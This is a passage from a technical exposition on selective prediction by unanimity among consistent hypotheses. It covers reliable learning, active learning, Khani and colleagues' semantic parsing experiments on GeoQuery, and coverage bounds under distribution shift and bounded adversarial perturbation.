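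A learner that kept a single rule from each lesson would have only approximately correct rules, so it would sometimes feed wrong values into the next lesson. Suppose a new step is true when two earlier steps are both true. The teacher presents an example in which all three steps are true, but the learner's rules wrongly give "false" for both earlier steps. The example then looks like evidence against the correct combination.

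For each step, Rivest and Sloan's learner instead keeps every candidate that fits the examples. It uses an example in a later lesson only if all the candidates for each earlier step agree about it, and otherwise discards the example and asks for another. The true candidate is always among those kept, so the agreed values are correct and mistakes never pass from one lesson to the next. The finished program may output "I don't know" for a rare case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. It can also identify the step that caused the doubt, so the learner can ask the teacher for more help with that step.

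The disagreement region later became important in *active learning*, where unlabelled inputs are easy to get, labels are hard to get, and the learner chooses which labels to request. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published an algorithm for this in 1994, known as CAL after their initials. It requests labels for exactly the inputs in the disagreement region, where the unanimity rule would abstain. After the examples at 0.2 and 0.7, it would request the label of 0.5 but not those of 0.1 or 0.9, which it can infer. As Hanneke explains, the number of labels CAL needs depends largely on how fast the probability of this region falls, so any bound on that probability gives a bound on the number of labels.

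In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener returned to the region where consistent hypotheses disagree and had the learner abstain there. They called guaranteed zero error "perfect learning" and worked out how much coverage it allows when the data are i.i.d. Khani and colleagues applied the rule to outputs with many parts. Balcan and colleagues analysed it for arbitrary test distributions. For linear decision boundaries, they also give an optimisation method that finds the distance from a test input to the nearest input on which consistent hypotheses disagree. Their open questions include how to do this efficiently for neural networks.

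## Checking agreement in practice: linear mappings and the semantic parsing experiments

To apply the unanimity rule, a program must determine whether all consistent hypotheses give the same output for an input. It usually can't check them one at a time. There are infinitely many cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.7, for example, and *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) points out that storing even a finite consistent set can take an exponential amount of memory. But the program doesn't need the whole set, because it only has to check whether two hypotheses in it disagree on the input.

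### Forcing the opposite label

When there are only two labels, the program can search for a disagreement with ordinary training software:

1. Find a hypothesis that fits the training examples, and note its label for the new input x.
2. Train again on the same examples, but allow only hypotheses that give x the opposite label.
3. If the second run also fits every training example, abstain. If it cannot, answer with the label from step 1.

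In the cut-off problem with examples at 0.2 and 0.7, suppose the first run returns a cut-off at 0.45, which gives 0.5 the label 1. The second run may use only cut-offs above 0.5. A cut-off at 0.6 fits both examples, so the program abstains. For the input 0.9, the second run may use only cut-offs above 0.9. These all give 0.7 the wrong label, so the program answers 1.

Balsubramani credits this test to a 2011 paper by Wiener and El-Yaniv. Instead of storing the consistent set, the test minimises training error under a constraint, which is feasible for many classes, including some infinite ones.

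The test needs a new training run for every input, and the search in step 2 must be exact. If the search misses a fitting hypothesis, the program treats the label of x as determined by the examples and may give a wrong answer. Stopping the search too early therefore removes the guarantee, whereas in ordinary training it only produces a somewhat worse hypothesis.

A program cannot try every alternative to a bag of output symbols because there are infinitely many, whereas a yes-or-no label has only one. Khani and colleagues avoid this search by using the structure of their mappings.

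### Writing the mappings as matrices

Khani and colleagues write a mapping as a matrix M, which has a row for each word and a column for each output symbol. Each entry is the number of copies of that symbol that the word contributes. A second matrix, S, holds the word counts of the training phrases, and a third, T, holds the symbol counts of their outputs. For the running example, the rows of S and the matching outputs are:

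| Phrase | area | of | cities | in | Ohio | Iowa | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cities in Ohio | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | city, OH |
| cities in Iowa | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | city, IA |
| area of Iowa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | area, IA |

Multiplying a row of S by M adds up the contributions of the words in that phrase, so a mapping M fits all the training examples if and only if SM = T. The consistent set contains every matrix of non-negative whole numbers that satisfies this equation. A new phrase is a row of word counts, x, and its output is xM. The program must check whether xM is the same for every M in the set.

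Khani and colleagues check agreement on an input x by solving two optimisation problems. They give each output symbol a random weight and score an output by adding up the weights of its symbols. The program then looks for the consistent mapping whose output for x has the highest score and the one whose output has the lowest. If the two scores are equal, it answers, and otherwise it abstains. Each search is an *integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number unknowns. Finding the largest and smallest possible count of each output symbol would instead take two optimisation problems per symbol.

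Suppose the weights are 0.7 for area, −1.2 for city and 0.4 for OH. All four consistent mappings turn "area of Ohio" into {area, OH}, so both searches return 1.1 and the program answers. "Area in Ohio" has four possible outputs:

| Possible output | Score |
| --- | --- |
| {area, OH} | 1.1 |
| {OH} | 0.4 |
| {area, city, OH} | −0.1 |
| {city, OH} | −0.8 |

The searches return 1.1 and −0.8, so the program abstains.

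The weights have to be random because fixed weights could give two different outputs the same score. If every symbol had weight 1, for example, {area, OH} and {city, OH} would tie. Two different outputs tie only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, and weights drawn from a normal distribution satisfy it with probability 0.

This method gives the full coverage of the unanimity rule, but it requires solving two integer linear programs for every phrase a user types. Integer linear programming is NP-hard, although good solvers exist.

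### Two mappings in place of all of them

The problem becomes much easier if the entries of M can be fractions. For instance, "area" could contribute 0.3 copies of a symbol and "of" could contribute 0.7. The larger consistent set is *convex*, meaning that every mapping on the straight line between two consistent mappings is also consistent. Khani and colleagues use this to avoid all optimisation after training. During training, the program chooses two mappings, M₁ and M₂. For a new input x, it computes xM₁ and xM₂, answers if they are equal, and abstains if they differ.

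In the two-word problem, where {a, b} maps to two copies of t, any two non-negative numbers that add up to 2 now form a consistent mapping. Suppose M₁ is "1 and 1" and M₂ is "1.3 and 0.7". For a alone, the outputs are 1 and 1.3, so the program abstains. For {a, a, b, b}, both outputs are 4, so it answers. In general, for i copies of a and j copies of b, the outputs differ by 0.3(i − j). They are equal exactly when i = j, and all consistent mappings agree on those bags.

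M₁ is the mapping that least squares chose for this problem. Comparing it with M₂ reveals the tie that no rounding tolerance could detect.

M₂ has to differ from M₁ in every way that consistent mappings can differ, because two arbitrary consistent mappings may agree on a word where a third disagrees. In the running example, one mapping may have "area" contribute the symbol area while another has "of" contribute it, and both may have "cities" contribute the symbol city. These two agree on "cities", but a third consistent mapping has "in" contribute city instead.

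To ensure this, the method first solves one linear program to find an M₁ in the interior of the consistent set. An entry of this M₁ is zero only if it is zero in every consistent mapping. M₁ can therefore be changed slightly in any direction that preserves SM = T, and the method picks M₂ at random from a small ball around M₁, restricted to those directions.

The proof is geometric. If some consistent mappings disagree on x, the mappings that give x the same output as M₁ form a slice with fewer dimensions than the whole set, like a line through a disc. A randomly chosen M₂ has probability 0 of being in that slice, so M₁ and M₂ give x different outputs with probability 1. At test time the program only adds up two sets of contributions, which takes time linear in the length of the phrase.

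### An adversary who knows both mappings

Khani and colleagues prove their result for a finite set of test inputs, which must not depend on the random draw of M₂. The theorem does not cover an adversary who has read both mappings and searches for an input on which the two agree but other consistent mappings disagree with them. The argument below extends the theorem's proof and is not a published result.

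If the inputs are bags of words, knowing the mappings doesn't help the adversary. A bag is a list of whole numbers, one for each word in a finite vocabulary, so the possible bags are *countable*, meaning that they can be arranged in an infinite sequence. For each bag in the disagreement region, the probability that M₁ and M₂ agree on it is 0. The probability that they agree on at least one such bag is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is also 0, so with probability 1 there is no such bag for the adversary to find.

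This argument fails for real-valued inputs, which are uncountable. Suppose three words a, b and c always appear together in training, and {a, b, c} maps to three copies of t. Let M₁ be (1, 1, 1) and M₂ be (1.3, 0.9, 0.8). The two mappings agree whenever 0.3 times the amount of a equals 0.1 times the amount of b plus 0.2 times the amount of c. An adversary who can choose real-valued amounts can always solve such an equation, whatever the entries of M₂ are. For example, both mappings output 4 when the amounts are 1, 3 and 0, but the mapping (3, 0, 0), which also fits the training data, outputs 3.

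That solution consists of whole numbers, so it is also an ordinary bag, {a, b, b, b}. It exists because M₂ in this example has only one decimal place. The proof assumes infinitely precise random numbers, but computers store rounded ones. At the usual precision of about 16 digits, the bad bags in this three-word problem would have extremely large counts, but in a problem with many undetermined words, bad bags could have smaller counts. A working program also has to treat two outputs as equal when they differ by no more than a rounding error, which makes a bad bag easier to find.

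The program could draw a new M₂ after each input arrives. The input then cannot depend on the draw, so the original proof applies, apart from rounding. The program could instead avoid random mappings and use a test that needs only exact arithmetic on whole numbers and fractions.

### Adding and subtracting training phrases

Such a test exists if M can also have negative entries. SM = T is then an ordinary system of linear equations. Khani and colleagues prove that all its solutions agree on x exactly when x lies in the *row space* of S, which means one can build x by adding and subtracting multiples of the training phrases.

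"Area of Ohio" passes this test:

"cities in Ohio" − "cities in Iowa" + "area of Iowa" = "area of Ohio"

The words "cities", "in" and "Iowa" cancel. The same steps applied to the outputs give

{city, OH} − {city, IA} + {area, IA} = {area, OH}.

Every mapping adds up contributions word by word, so every mapping that fits the three training phrases must give "area of Ohio" this output. If x = αS for some coefficients α, then xM = αSM = αT for every consistent M.

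"Area in Ohio" is outside the row space. In each training phrase, and therefore in any combination of them, "area" occurs exactly as often as "of", but "area in Ohio" has one "area" and no "of". We can use this to build two consistent mappings that disagree. If we take any consistent mapping, add one copy of a symbol to the contribution of "area", and subtract one copy from the contribution of "of", the training outputs stay the same but the output for "area in Ohio" changes. Some change of this kind exists whenever x is outside the row space, which proves the other half of the result.

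The row-space test is also known from linear regression. Balsubramani describes a learner for noise-free data that answers if the new point is a linear combination of the points it has already seen. Otherwise it abstains and then receives the correct value. Each abstention adds a point that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so in n dimensions the learner abstains at most n times, even if an adversary chooses the points.

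Khani and colleagues use the same fact to label fewer examples. A training phrase already in the row space of earlier phrases cannot let the program answer anything new, so they go through the phrases in order and request an output only for those outside that space. In their experiment, this method reached the same coverage as random selection with half as many labelled examples.

### Why relaxing the constraints keeps precision and loses coverage

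Allowing fractions enlarges the set of consistent mappings, and allowing negative numbers enlarges it further. If the true mapping was in the original set, it is also in the larger ones, so unanimous answers are still correct. But the mappings in a larger set can disagree on more inputs, so the program abstains more often.

The table shows what the program can conclude about a alone from a single training example.

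| Training example | Non-negative whole numbers | Non-negative fractions | Any real numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, a} gives 2 copies of t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, b} gives 0 copies | 0 | 0 | don't know |
| {a, a, b} gives 1 copy | 0 | don't know | don't know |

In the last row, the only whole-number solution is that a contributes 0 and b contributes 1. If fractions are allowed, a could contribute 0.25 and b could contribute 0.5. In the middle row, a and b must both contribute 0 unless negative numbers are allowed. They could then contribute 1 and −1.

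The running example contains a similar loss. If all entries are non-negative, the three training phrases determine the meaning of "Ohio". If negative entries are allowed, "Ohio" could contribute two copies of OH, "Iowa" could contribute OH and IA, and "cities" and "area" could each contribute −1 copies of OH. All three training phrases would still have the right outputs, so the program can no longer answer for "Ohio" alone. It can still answer for "area of Ohio", because the extra copy of OH from "Ohio" cancels the −1 from "area".

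### The experiment on artificial data

Khani and colleagues first tested the methods on data that satisfied all the methods' assumptions. They generated a true mapping from 50 *source atoms*, analogous to words, to 20 *target atoms*, analogous to output symbols. Each source atom contributed at most two target atoms. They used 120 training examples and 50 test examples, and each input contained 5 to 10 source atoms. The source atoms fell into 10 clusters, and every input used atoms from only one cluster.

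The integer, linear-programming and linear-system versions all had 100% precision for every amount of training data. The relaxed versions needed slightly more data to reach the same coverage, but all three eventually answered every test input. The perfect precision confirms that the programs worked as intended, but it was almost guaranteed because the true mapping was in the class by construction. The speed at which coverage rose is more informative, although it depends on the clusters. With about five atoms per cluster, five independent training inputs from a cluster are enough to determine all its atoms.

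The team then compared the linear-algebra approach with the least-squares point estimate when the training inputs were unfavourable. For each of three fractions (20%, 50% and 70%), they drew 100 random subsets of the training examples. They scored both methods on each subset by F1, which combines precision and recall. They displayed two of the resulting cases, those with the largest and smallest gaps between the methods. These are roughly the worst subset for the point estimate and the worst for unanimous prediction. Unanimous prediction had 100% precision in both, but its coverage varied.

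Khani and colleagues call these inputs adversarial, but their adversary only picks from random subsets. A real attacker could search for the training inputs that do the most harm, so the experiment probably understates how far the point estimate's precision and the coverage of unanimous prediction can fall.

### Questions about US geography

GeoQuery is a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states". Each comes with a *logical form*, a formal query that a computer can run on a database. Translating questions into logical forms is called *semantic parsing*. Khani and colleagues ran the linear-system version of their method on the standard split of 600 training and 280 test questions. Training took less than 30 seconds.

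Real questions are not bags of independent words, so the team changed the data in several ways before applying the method.

| Choice | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Replace names such as "Ohio" with their type | Leaves 172 different words and 57 different predicates (the symbols of the query language) |
| Use pairs of neighbouring words as source atoms | Separates "largest river", where "largest" means longest, from "largest city", where it means biggest |
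| Add an artificial word to the end of every question | Can account for a predicate that does not come from any particular word |
| Attach an argument position to each predicate | Separates "cities of Texas" from "cities traversed by the Columbia" |
| Merge the predicates *loc* and *traverse* | Removes the need to tell them apart |
| Drop training examples that the best-fitting mapping does not reproduce exactly | Leaves a system of equations that has a solution |

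The method outputs a bag of predicates, which the program then has to arrange into a logical form. An arrangement counts as compatible if the training set contains the same combinations of predicates. The program answers if exactly one arrangement is compatible, and otherwise abstains.

Every answer the program gave was correct, regardless of the number of training examples. With the full training set, it recovered the right bag of predicates for 70% of the test questions. For 84% of those, only one arrangement was compatible, so it produced full logical forms for 59% of the test questions.

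That is about 165 correct answers and no errors. If the program's true error rate on the questions it answers were p, it would get 165 in a row right with probability (1 − p)^165, which falls to 5% when p is 1.8%. The result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 2%, but it cannot distinguish a program that never errs from one that errs once in 200 answers.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are independent draws from the questions users will ask, and the unanimity rule is meant to work without that assumption. All 880 GeoQuery questions come from one collection, so the experiment gives good evidence of high precision on familiar kinds of question but didn't test precision under a distribution shift.

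The proof cannot fill this gap, because GeoQuery violates its assumptions. Pairs of words capture some context but not all of it. No single mapping fitted every training example, so the team had to drop some examples. The final step can fail even if the bag of predicates is correct, because the right arrangement may never have occurred in training while a wrong one did.

Allowing negative entries can only reduce coverage on data that satisfy the assumptions, but another violation in GeoQuery made them useful. One predicate appears in the logical form of every question without a proper noun. A mapping can reproduce this pattern if the artificial word at the end contributes the predicate and every proper noun contributes minus one copy of it. The version with non-negative entries rules out such mappings, and it modelled GeoQuery less well than the linear system.

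*Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016), a set of talk slides on this work, ends with the question of whether the assumptions can be weaker.

### How the result compares with other parsers

The best GeoQuery parser that Khani and colleagues cite, from *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011), had 91.1% precision and recall. On 280 questions, that would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The unanimous parser got 165 right and none wrong, and left 115 unanswered. Which parser is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and "don't know" earns 0, the two parsers tie when a wrong answer loses 3.6 points, because the 2011 parser's 90 extra right answers come with 25 errors.

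The two figures measure slightly different things. Liang, Jordan and Klein counted an answer as correct if the logical form returned the right result from the database, which a wrong logical form can do by luck. The highest accuracy on logical forms in their comparison was 88.6%, for a different parser. They also chose an example word by hand for each predicate, such as "city" for the predicate *city*. Without these words, their accuracy was about three percentage points lower.

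However, their parser learned from questions paired with answers, which are easier to collect than logical forms but more ambiguous. Khani and colleagues give the example of "area of Ohio" with the answer 44825, which is both the state's area in square miles and the zip code of a place called Chatfield. They describe an extension of their method to data in which each training example has a list of candidate outputs. The program treats the choice of candidate as another unknown and answers only if all consistent combinations of choices and mappings give the same output.

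Precise, a parser that Popescu and colleagues built in 2003, had already reached 100% precision on GeoQuery. It matches words to database entries with hand-written rules and gives no answer to questions it cannot handle. Liang, Jordan and Klein list its accuracy on all 880 questions as 77.5%, well above 59%. The 2016 program's advance was to learn its mapping from examples, so nobody had to write the rules for a new subject by hand.

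Khani and colleagues suggest combining their unanimity check with other methods. A conventional parser could answer every question while the check marks 59% of the answers as certain. In a critical application, people could handle the questions on which the check abstains.

### The same kind of check for image classifiers

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies the idea to images. A neural network first converts each image into a list of 512 numbers, treated as a point in space. Each hypothesis is a rule that assigns a score to every possible label at each point. The *margin* of a label is its score minus the highest score of any other label. The hypothesis class contains only rules whose margins change by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance.

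This limit makes agreement easy to certify. Suppose every consistent rule gives a labelled image a margin of at least 2, and L is 4. The margin then stays above zero for any image less than 0.5 away, so every consistent rule gives that image the same label and the program answers. Like the relaxations of Khani and colleagues, the bounds are conservative, so the program may miss some agreement but never certifies agreement that does not exist.

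Coverage depended heavily on which images had labels. With labels for 50 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the maximum coverage was 80% when an algorithm picked images whose neighborhoods together contained as many other images as possible. It was 51% when the 50 images were random and 14% when an algorithm picked images as far apart as possible.

More labels sometimes reduced coverage. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, maximum coverage under the first selection method fell from 78% to 61% as the share of labelled images rose from 0.5% to 5%. Adding labels could not reduce coverage if the hypothesis class were fixed, but Khosravani explains that each new set of labels led to a newly trained rule with different margins and a different L.

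## How much coverage unanimous prediction gives up

The coverage of unanimous prediction depends on the hypothesis class, the true rule, and the distributions of training and test inputs. Unanimous prediction abstains exactly on the disagreement region, so when test inputs come from the training distribution P, its coverage is 1 minus the probability of that region under P.

### Cut-offs and intervals

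For cut-offs, the probability that the learner abstains is at most 2/(n + 1), whatever P is. The n training inputs and the test input are independent draws from P, so each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the test input. The learner abstains only if no training input lies between the test input and the true cut-off. At most two of the n + 1 inputs have no other input between them and the cut-off, namely the nearest one below it and the nearest one at or above it. With 99 training examples, the learner therefore abstains on at most 2% of test inputs on average.

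Hanneke generalizes this argument. Two training examples, one on each side of the true cut-off, rule out every hypothesis that the full training set does. For any class, Hanneke's version uses the smallest subset of the training examples that leaves the same hypotheses consistent as the full set does. The average abstention rate after n examples is at most the average size of this subset for n + 1 examples, divided by n + 1.

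Suppose the hypotheses are intervals instead of cut-offs, where an interval gives label 1 to the inputs inside it and label 0 to the rest, and can be as small as a single point. If every training input has label 0, then for any input x outside the training set, an interval containing only x fits all the examples and gives x label 1. An interval that contains neither x nor any training input also fits, and gives x label 0. The learner therefore abstains on every input outside the training set, however many negative examples it has.

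The VC dimension has only risen from 1 to 2, and a point estimate is still accurate. With 100 examples drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the largest gap between neighbouring examples is about 0.05 on average. Any interval that fits the negative examples lies inside one gap, so if the true interval is very short, each consistent hypothesis errs on roughly 5% of inputs at most. But the hypotheses may err in different places, which together cover the whole line.

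If the true interval has length 0.001, there is about a 90% chance that 100 uniform examples all miss it. Once an example lands inside it, every consistent interval must contain that example, and consistent intervals can disagree only in the gaps around the two end points. For any true interval of positive length, coverage under uniform inputs therefore approaches 1 as examples accumulate. However, no fixed number of examples guarantees high coverage for all true intervals, because the interval could always be shorter.

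### The disagreement coefficient

The *disagreement coefficient*, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how large a region nearly correct hypotheses can dispute. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of inputs from P. The coefficient is the largest value of

(probability that at least two hypotheses in B(r) disagree on an input) / r

over all r above some small number r₀.

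Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true cut-off is 0.5. For small r, B(r) contains the cut-offs from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r. Their predictions differ on a region of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2. Suppose instead that the true rule is an interval of length 0.001, and take r = 0.01. Any interval of length 0.009 differs from the true one on at most 1% of inputs, and together these intervals cover every input. The region where predictions differ therefore has length 1, and the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. At r = 0.001, the ratio is 1,000.

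In *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) explain how the disagreement coefficient limits abstention. Consistent hypotheses have errors of about d/n with high probability, so they all lie inside B(r) for an r of about that size, and the abstention rate is at most r times the coefficient. If r is 1%, a coefficient of 2 limits abstention to 2% of inputs, while a coefficient of 100 gives a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. They also prove, in a setting that allows label noise, that the abstention rate can fall fast exactly when the coefficient grows very slowly as r₀ shrinks.

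### The star number

A learner cannot compute the disagreement coefficient for the true rule because it does not know that rule. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the *star number*, which depends only on the hypothesis class. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a central hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that differs from the central one on that input and no other input in the set.

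The star number for cut-offs is 2. With inputs 0.4 and 0.6 and a central cut-off at 0.5, moving the cut-off to 0.3 changes only the label of 0.4, and moving it to 0.7 changes only the label of 0.6. With three inputs, at least two would lie on the same side of the central cut-off, and moving the cut-off past the farther one would also change the label of the nearer one.

The star number is infinite for intervals because the central interval can miss all the chosen inputs, and for each input there is a tiny interval that contains only that one. But if intervals must have length at least w and inputs lie between 0 and 1, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number is about 2/w. For example, a minimum length of 0.1 gives a star number between 20 and 22.

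They also prove that the star number, written s, is the largest value the disagreement coefficient can take over all distributions and true rules. It is also the largest number of examples that one could ever need to keep in order to preserve the consistent set. The average abstention rate is therefore at most s/(n + 1), which for cut-offs is the 2/(n + 1) derived above. Hanneke adds a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a single training set:

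abstention rate ≤ (21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/n.

For cut-offs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.1% after 10,000 examples. Its constants are loose, since after 99 examples it gives more than 100%, although the average is at most 2%.

If the star number is infinite, no bound of this kind can hold for every distribution and true rule. For any n, choose 100n inputs with the star property, let P be uniform over them, and let the central hypothesis be the true rule. The learner sees at most n of these inputs in training. For each of the others, the central hypothesis and the hypothesis that differs from it only on that input both fit the training examples, so the learner abstains on at least 99% of the inputs.

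An infinite star number can reduce the unanimity rule's coverage to zero, but it adds only a logarithmic factor to the error bound for a point estimate chosen by ERM. Hanneke shows that, for a class with finite VC dimension, the best general bound on the error of consistent hypotheses shrinks like 1/n if the star number is finite and like (log n)/n if it is infinite. Many common classes have an infinite star number, including straight-line boundaries in the plane and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes.

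### Perfect selective classification

El-Yaniv and Wiener study *perfect selective classification*, in which a learner may abstain but must be guaranteed to make no errors on the inputs it labels, for any distribution and any true rule in the class. The unanimity rule has the highest coverage of any such learner, so any upper bound on its coverage applies to all of them.

For a finite class H, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

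coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

The proof resembles the one for ERM, but it counts sets of hypotheses. If the hypotheses in a set disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, they can all fit the training data only if they agree on every training input, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^n. There are at most 2^|H| such sets, so by the union bound, the probability that all the hypotheses in any such set fit the training data is at most 2^|H| × (1 − ε)^n. The logarithm of 2^|H| is |H| ln 2, where the ERM bound has ln|H|.

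With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the ERM bound limits the error to 1%, while the coverage bound for unanimous prediction guarantees only 30% coverage. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would take about 70,000 examples. With a million hypotheses, the coverage bound guarantees nothing until n exceeds about 693,000.

Some classes need a number of examples proportional to |H|. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each hypothesis gives label 1 to a single input and label 0 to the rest, so a training input with label 0 rules out at most one hypothesis. For 1,000 such hypotheses and 1,000 examples, they construct a distribution under which coverage is at most about 88% with probability at least 1/4. That is well above the guaranteed 30%, but both numbers depend on |H|/n. Other classes of the same size do much better. If the hypotheses are cut-offs at 1,000 places, the average abstention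 rate is still at most 2/(n + 1).

### Straight boundaries and rectangles

For straight-line boundaries in the plane, coverage can be zero even with unlimited training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true boundary running between them. Because of this bulge, a straight line can cut off the piece between any two neighbouring training inputs on the same arc while leaving every training input on its correct side. Every unseen input lies on such a piece, so some consistent line gives it the wrong label. Each line mislabels only a small piece, and more data makes the pieces shorter, but every piece still has a consistent line that mislabels it. The VC dimension here is 3, so ERM learns this problem easily.

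If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian distributions, coverage does approach 1. A new input is certain to have label 1 if it lies inside the polygon whose corners are the outermost training inputs with label 1. On the arcs, every training input is a corner, and the polygon contains no other part of its arc. When the inputs are Gaussian, most lie well inside the polygon and few are corners. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this to show that, for Gaussian inputs in m dimensions and a fixed δ, the abstention rate is at most of order (log n)^(m²)/n.

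This formula is of little practical use beyond a few dimensions. For m = 2 and a million examples, (ln n)⁴/n is about 3.6%, ignoring an unknown constant factor. For m = 10, the exponent is 100, and the expression falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10^280. The exponent is this large partly because of the method of proof. El-Yaniv and Wiener's count of corners grows only like (log n)^(m−1) on average, and combining it with Hanneke's averaging argument gives an average abstention rate of order (log n)^(m−1)/n. For m = 10, that expression falls below 1 at around 10^14 examples, which is still far more than anyone would label.

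Rectangles are another difficult class. Following up Rivest and Sloan's work on reliable learning, Kivinen proved that the number of examples needed to learn them without errors grows exponentially with the dimension.

Unanimous prediction can need far more examples than ERM when the inputs have many dimensions. Suppose the inputs are uniform in an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the true rectangle contains only the centre point, and the learner also has the centre as an example with label 1. For a test input x, the smallest rectangle containing both the centre and x fits the examples unless a training input with label 0 lies inside it. If it fits, it gives x the label 1 while the true rectangle gives x the label 0, so the learner must abstain. The rectangle's sides have an average length of 1/4, so its average volume is (1/4)^m. In 10 dimensions, that is about one in a million,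 and even 100,000 examples would give a coverage of less than 10%. Each further dimension multiplies the number of examples needed by about four. The VC dimension is only 2m, so the number that ERM needs grows roughly in proportion to m.

Instead of relying on these worst cases, a user can apply a bound that Hanneke proves, which is computed from the training set. After each training example, there is a smallest subset of the examples seen so far that leaves the same consistent set. Let c be the largest size this subset ever reaches. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate is at most 16(2c + ln(3/δ))/n. In the interval problem, suppose the first example with label 1 is the twentieth. All 19 negative examples before it were needed to leave the same consistent set, so c is 19, and after 10,000 examples the bound is about 6.7% for δ = 0.05. The user can also run the rule on fresh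 unlabeled inputs from P and count how often it abstains.

### When test inputs come from a different distribution

If test inputs come from Q, the abstention rate is the probability under Q that an input falls in the disagreement region, and coverage is 1 minus that rate. The two bounds on a point estimate's error under Q also hold for the abstention rate. The abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If no input is more than k times as likely under Q as under P, it is also at most k times the rate under P.

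Both bounds can be exact. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and after training the disputed gap runs from 0.49 to 0.51. If Q is uniform over this gap, the learner abstains on every test input. The total variation distance is 0.98, so the first bound gives 2% + 98% = 100%. Q is 50 times as dense as P in the gap, so the second bound gives 50 × 2% = 100%. A large shift can also raise coverage. If Q is uniform between 0 and 0.4, the distance is 0.6, but the learner answers every test input.

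An adversary can produce the first outcome by looking at the training data and then sending only inputs from the gap. If Q is fixed in advance, more training data may help, because the gap keeps shrinking around the true cut-off. But more data doesn't help in regions where P never produces inputs. If the true cut-off is 0.6 and training inputs never fall between 0.3 and 0.7, the learner abstains on everything in that range however many examples it receives. If all the test inputs lie there, its coverage stays at zero.

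Balcan and colleagues define a measure that separates these cases. The *P→Q reliable correctness* of a learner is the average share of inputs from Q on which it can guarantee its answer, after training on n examples from P. For the unanimity rule, this is simply its average coverage under Q. To bound it, they change the disagreement coefficient so that P determines which hypotheses are close to the true rule, while Q determines the probability of the region they dispute. With this *P→Q disagreement coefficient* Θ, computed over all r of at least ε, they prove that

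average coverage under Q ≥ 1 − Θε − δ,

provided n is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5, P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. Cut-offs within r of the true one disagree over a region of length 2r, and Q is five times as dense there as P, so Θ is 10. If P and Q swap roles, Θ is 2. Training on inputs near the true boundary therefore prepares the learner better for inputs from the whole range than training on the whole range does for inputs near the boundary. In the blind-spot example, every cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 agrees with the true one on all training inputs, but for each test input, at least two of these cut-offs disagree. Θ is therefore 1/ε, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee of coverage.

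Θ can also be small when P and Q have no inputs in common. Suppose the hypotheses are straight boundaries through the centre of the plane, training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 about that centre, and test inputs around a circle of radius 2. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound based on it is useless. But each hypothesis labels an input only by its direction from the centre, so Θ is 2, the same as with no shift.

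Balcan and colleagues bound Θ for straight boundaries when P and Q are both *log-concave*, a family of distributions that includes Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. They also analyze sufficiently smooth curved boundaries and some heavier-tailed choices of Q. Θ is useful for understanding which shifts are harmless, but a learner usually cannot compute it before deployment because it depends on the true rule and on Q.

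### When an adversary alters ordinary inputs

An adversary who can move each ordinary input only a limited distance has less power than one who chooses Q freely. Balcan and colleagues call their learner, which attaches a guaranteed radius to each answer, *robustly reliable*. A radius of zero guarantees only the label of the input as received, and a radius of −1 means the learner abstains.

A large region of guaranteed answers is not enough, because the adversary may push inputs out of it. Balcan and colleagues therefore define the *safely reliable region*. It contains an ordinary input if the learner still gives an answer with radius at least η₂ after any move of up to η₁. They calculate its probability for straight boundaries through the centre, when P is log-concave with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The guaranteed share depends on what counts as a correct answer:

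| Correct answer | Guaranteed share of inputs | With η₁ = η₂ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True label of the altered input | 1 − 2η₁ | 90% |
| True label of the original input | 1 − 2(η₁ + η₂) | 80% |
| True label of the original input, if the adversary alters only inputs with label 0 | 1 − (η₁ + η₂) | 90% |

The last row fits loan applications, where label 1 means approval and an applicant who deserves approval has no reason to change anything. One must subtract a term from each share to account for the limited training data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this term stays small if the number of examples is proportional to the square of the dimension, whereas rectangles need exponentially many examples.

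The loss of 2η₁ comes from a strip along the true boundary. With plenty of training data, the disagreement region is a thin band around that boundary, and the adversary can push an input into it only from within a distance of η₁. Under these distributions, a strip of width 2η₁ has a probability of at most 2η₁, so the guarantee in the first row reaches zero when the adversary can move inputs by half a standard deviation. Actual coverage may be much higher. For a Gaussian, the strip at that distance would contain 38% of inputs, so the learner would still answer about 62% of them whatever the adversary did.

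## Accepting a few errors to answer more, given a batch of unlabelled test inputs

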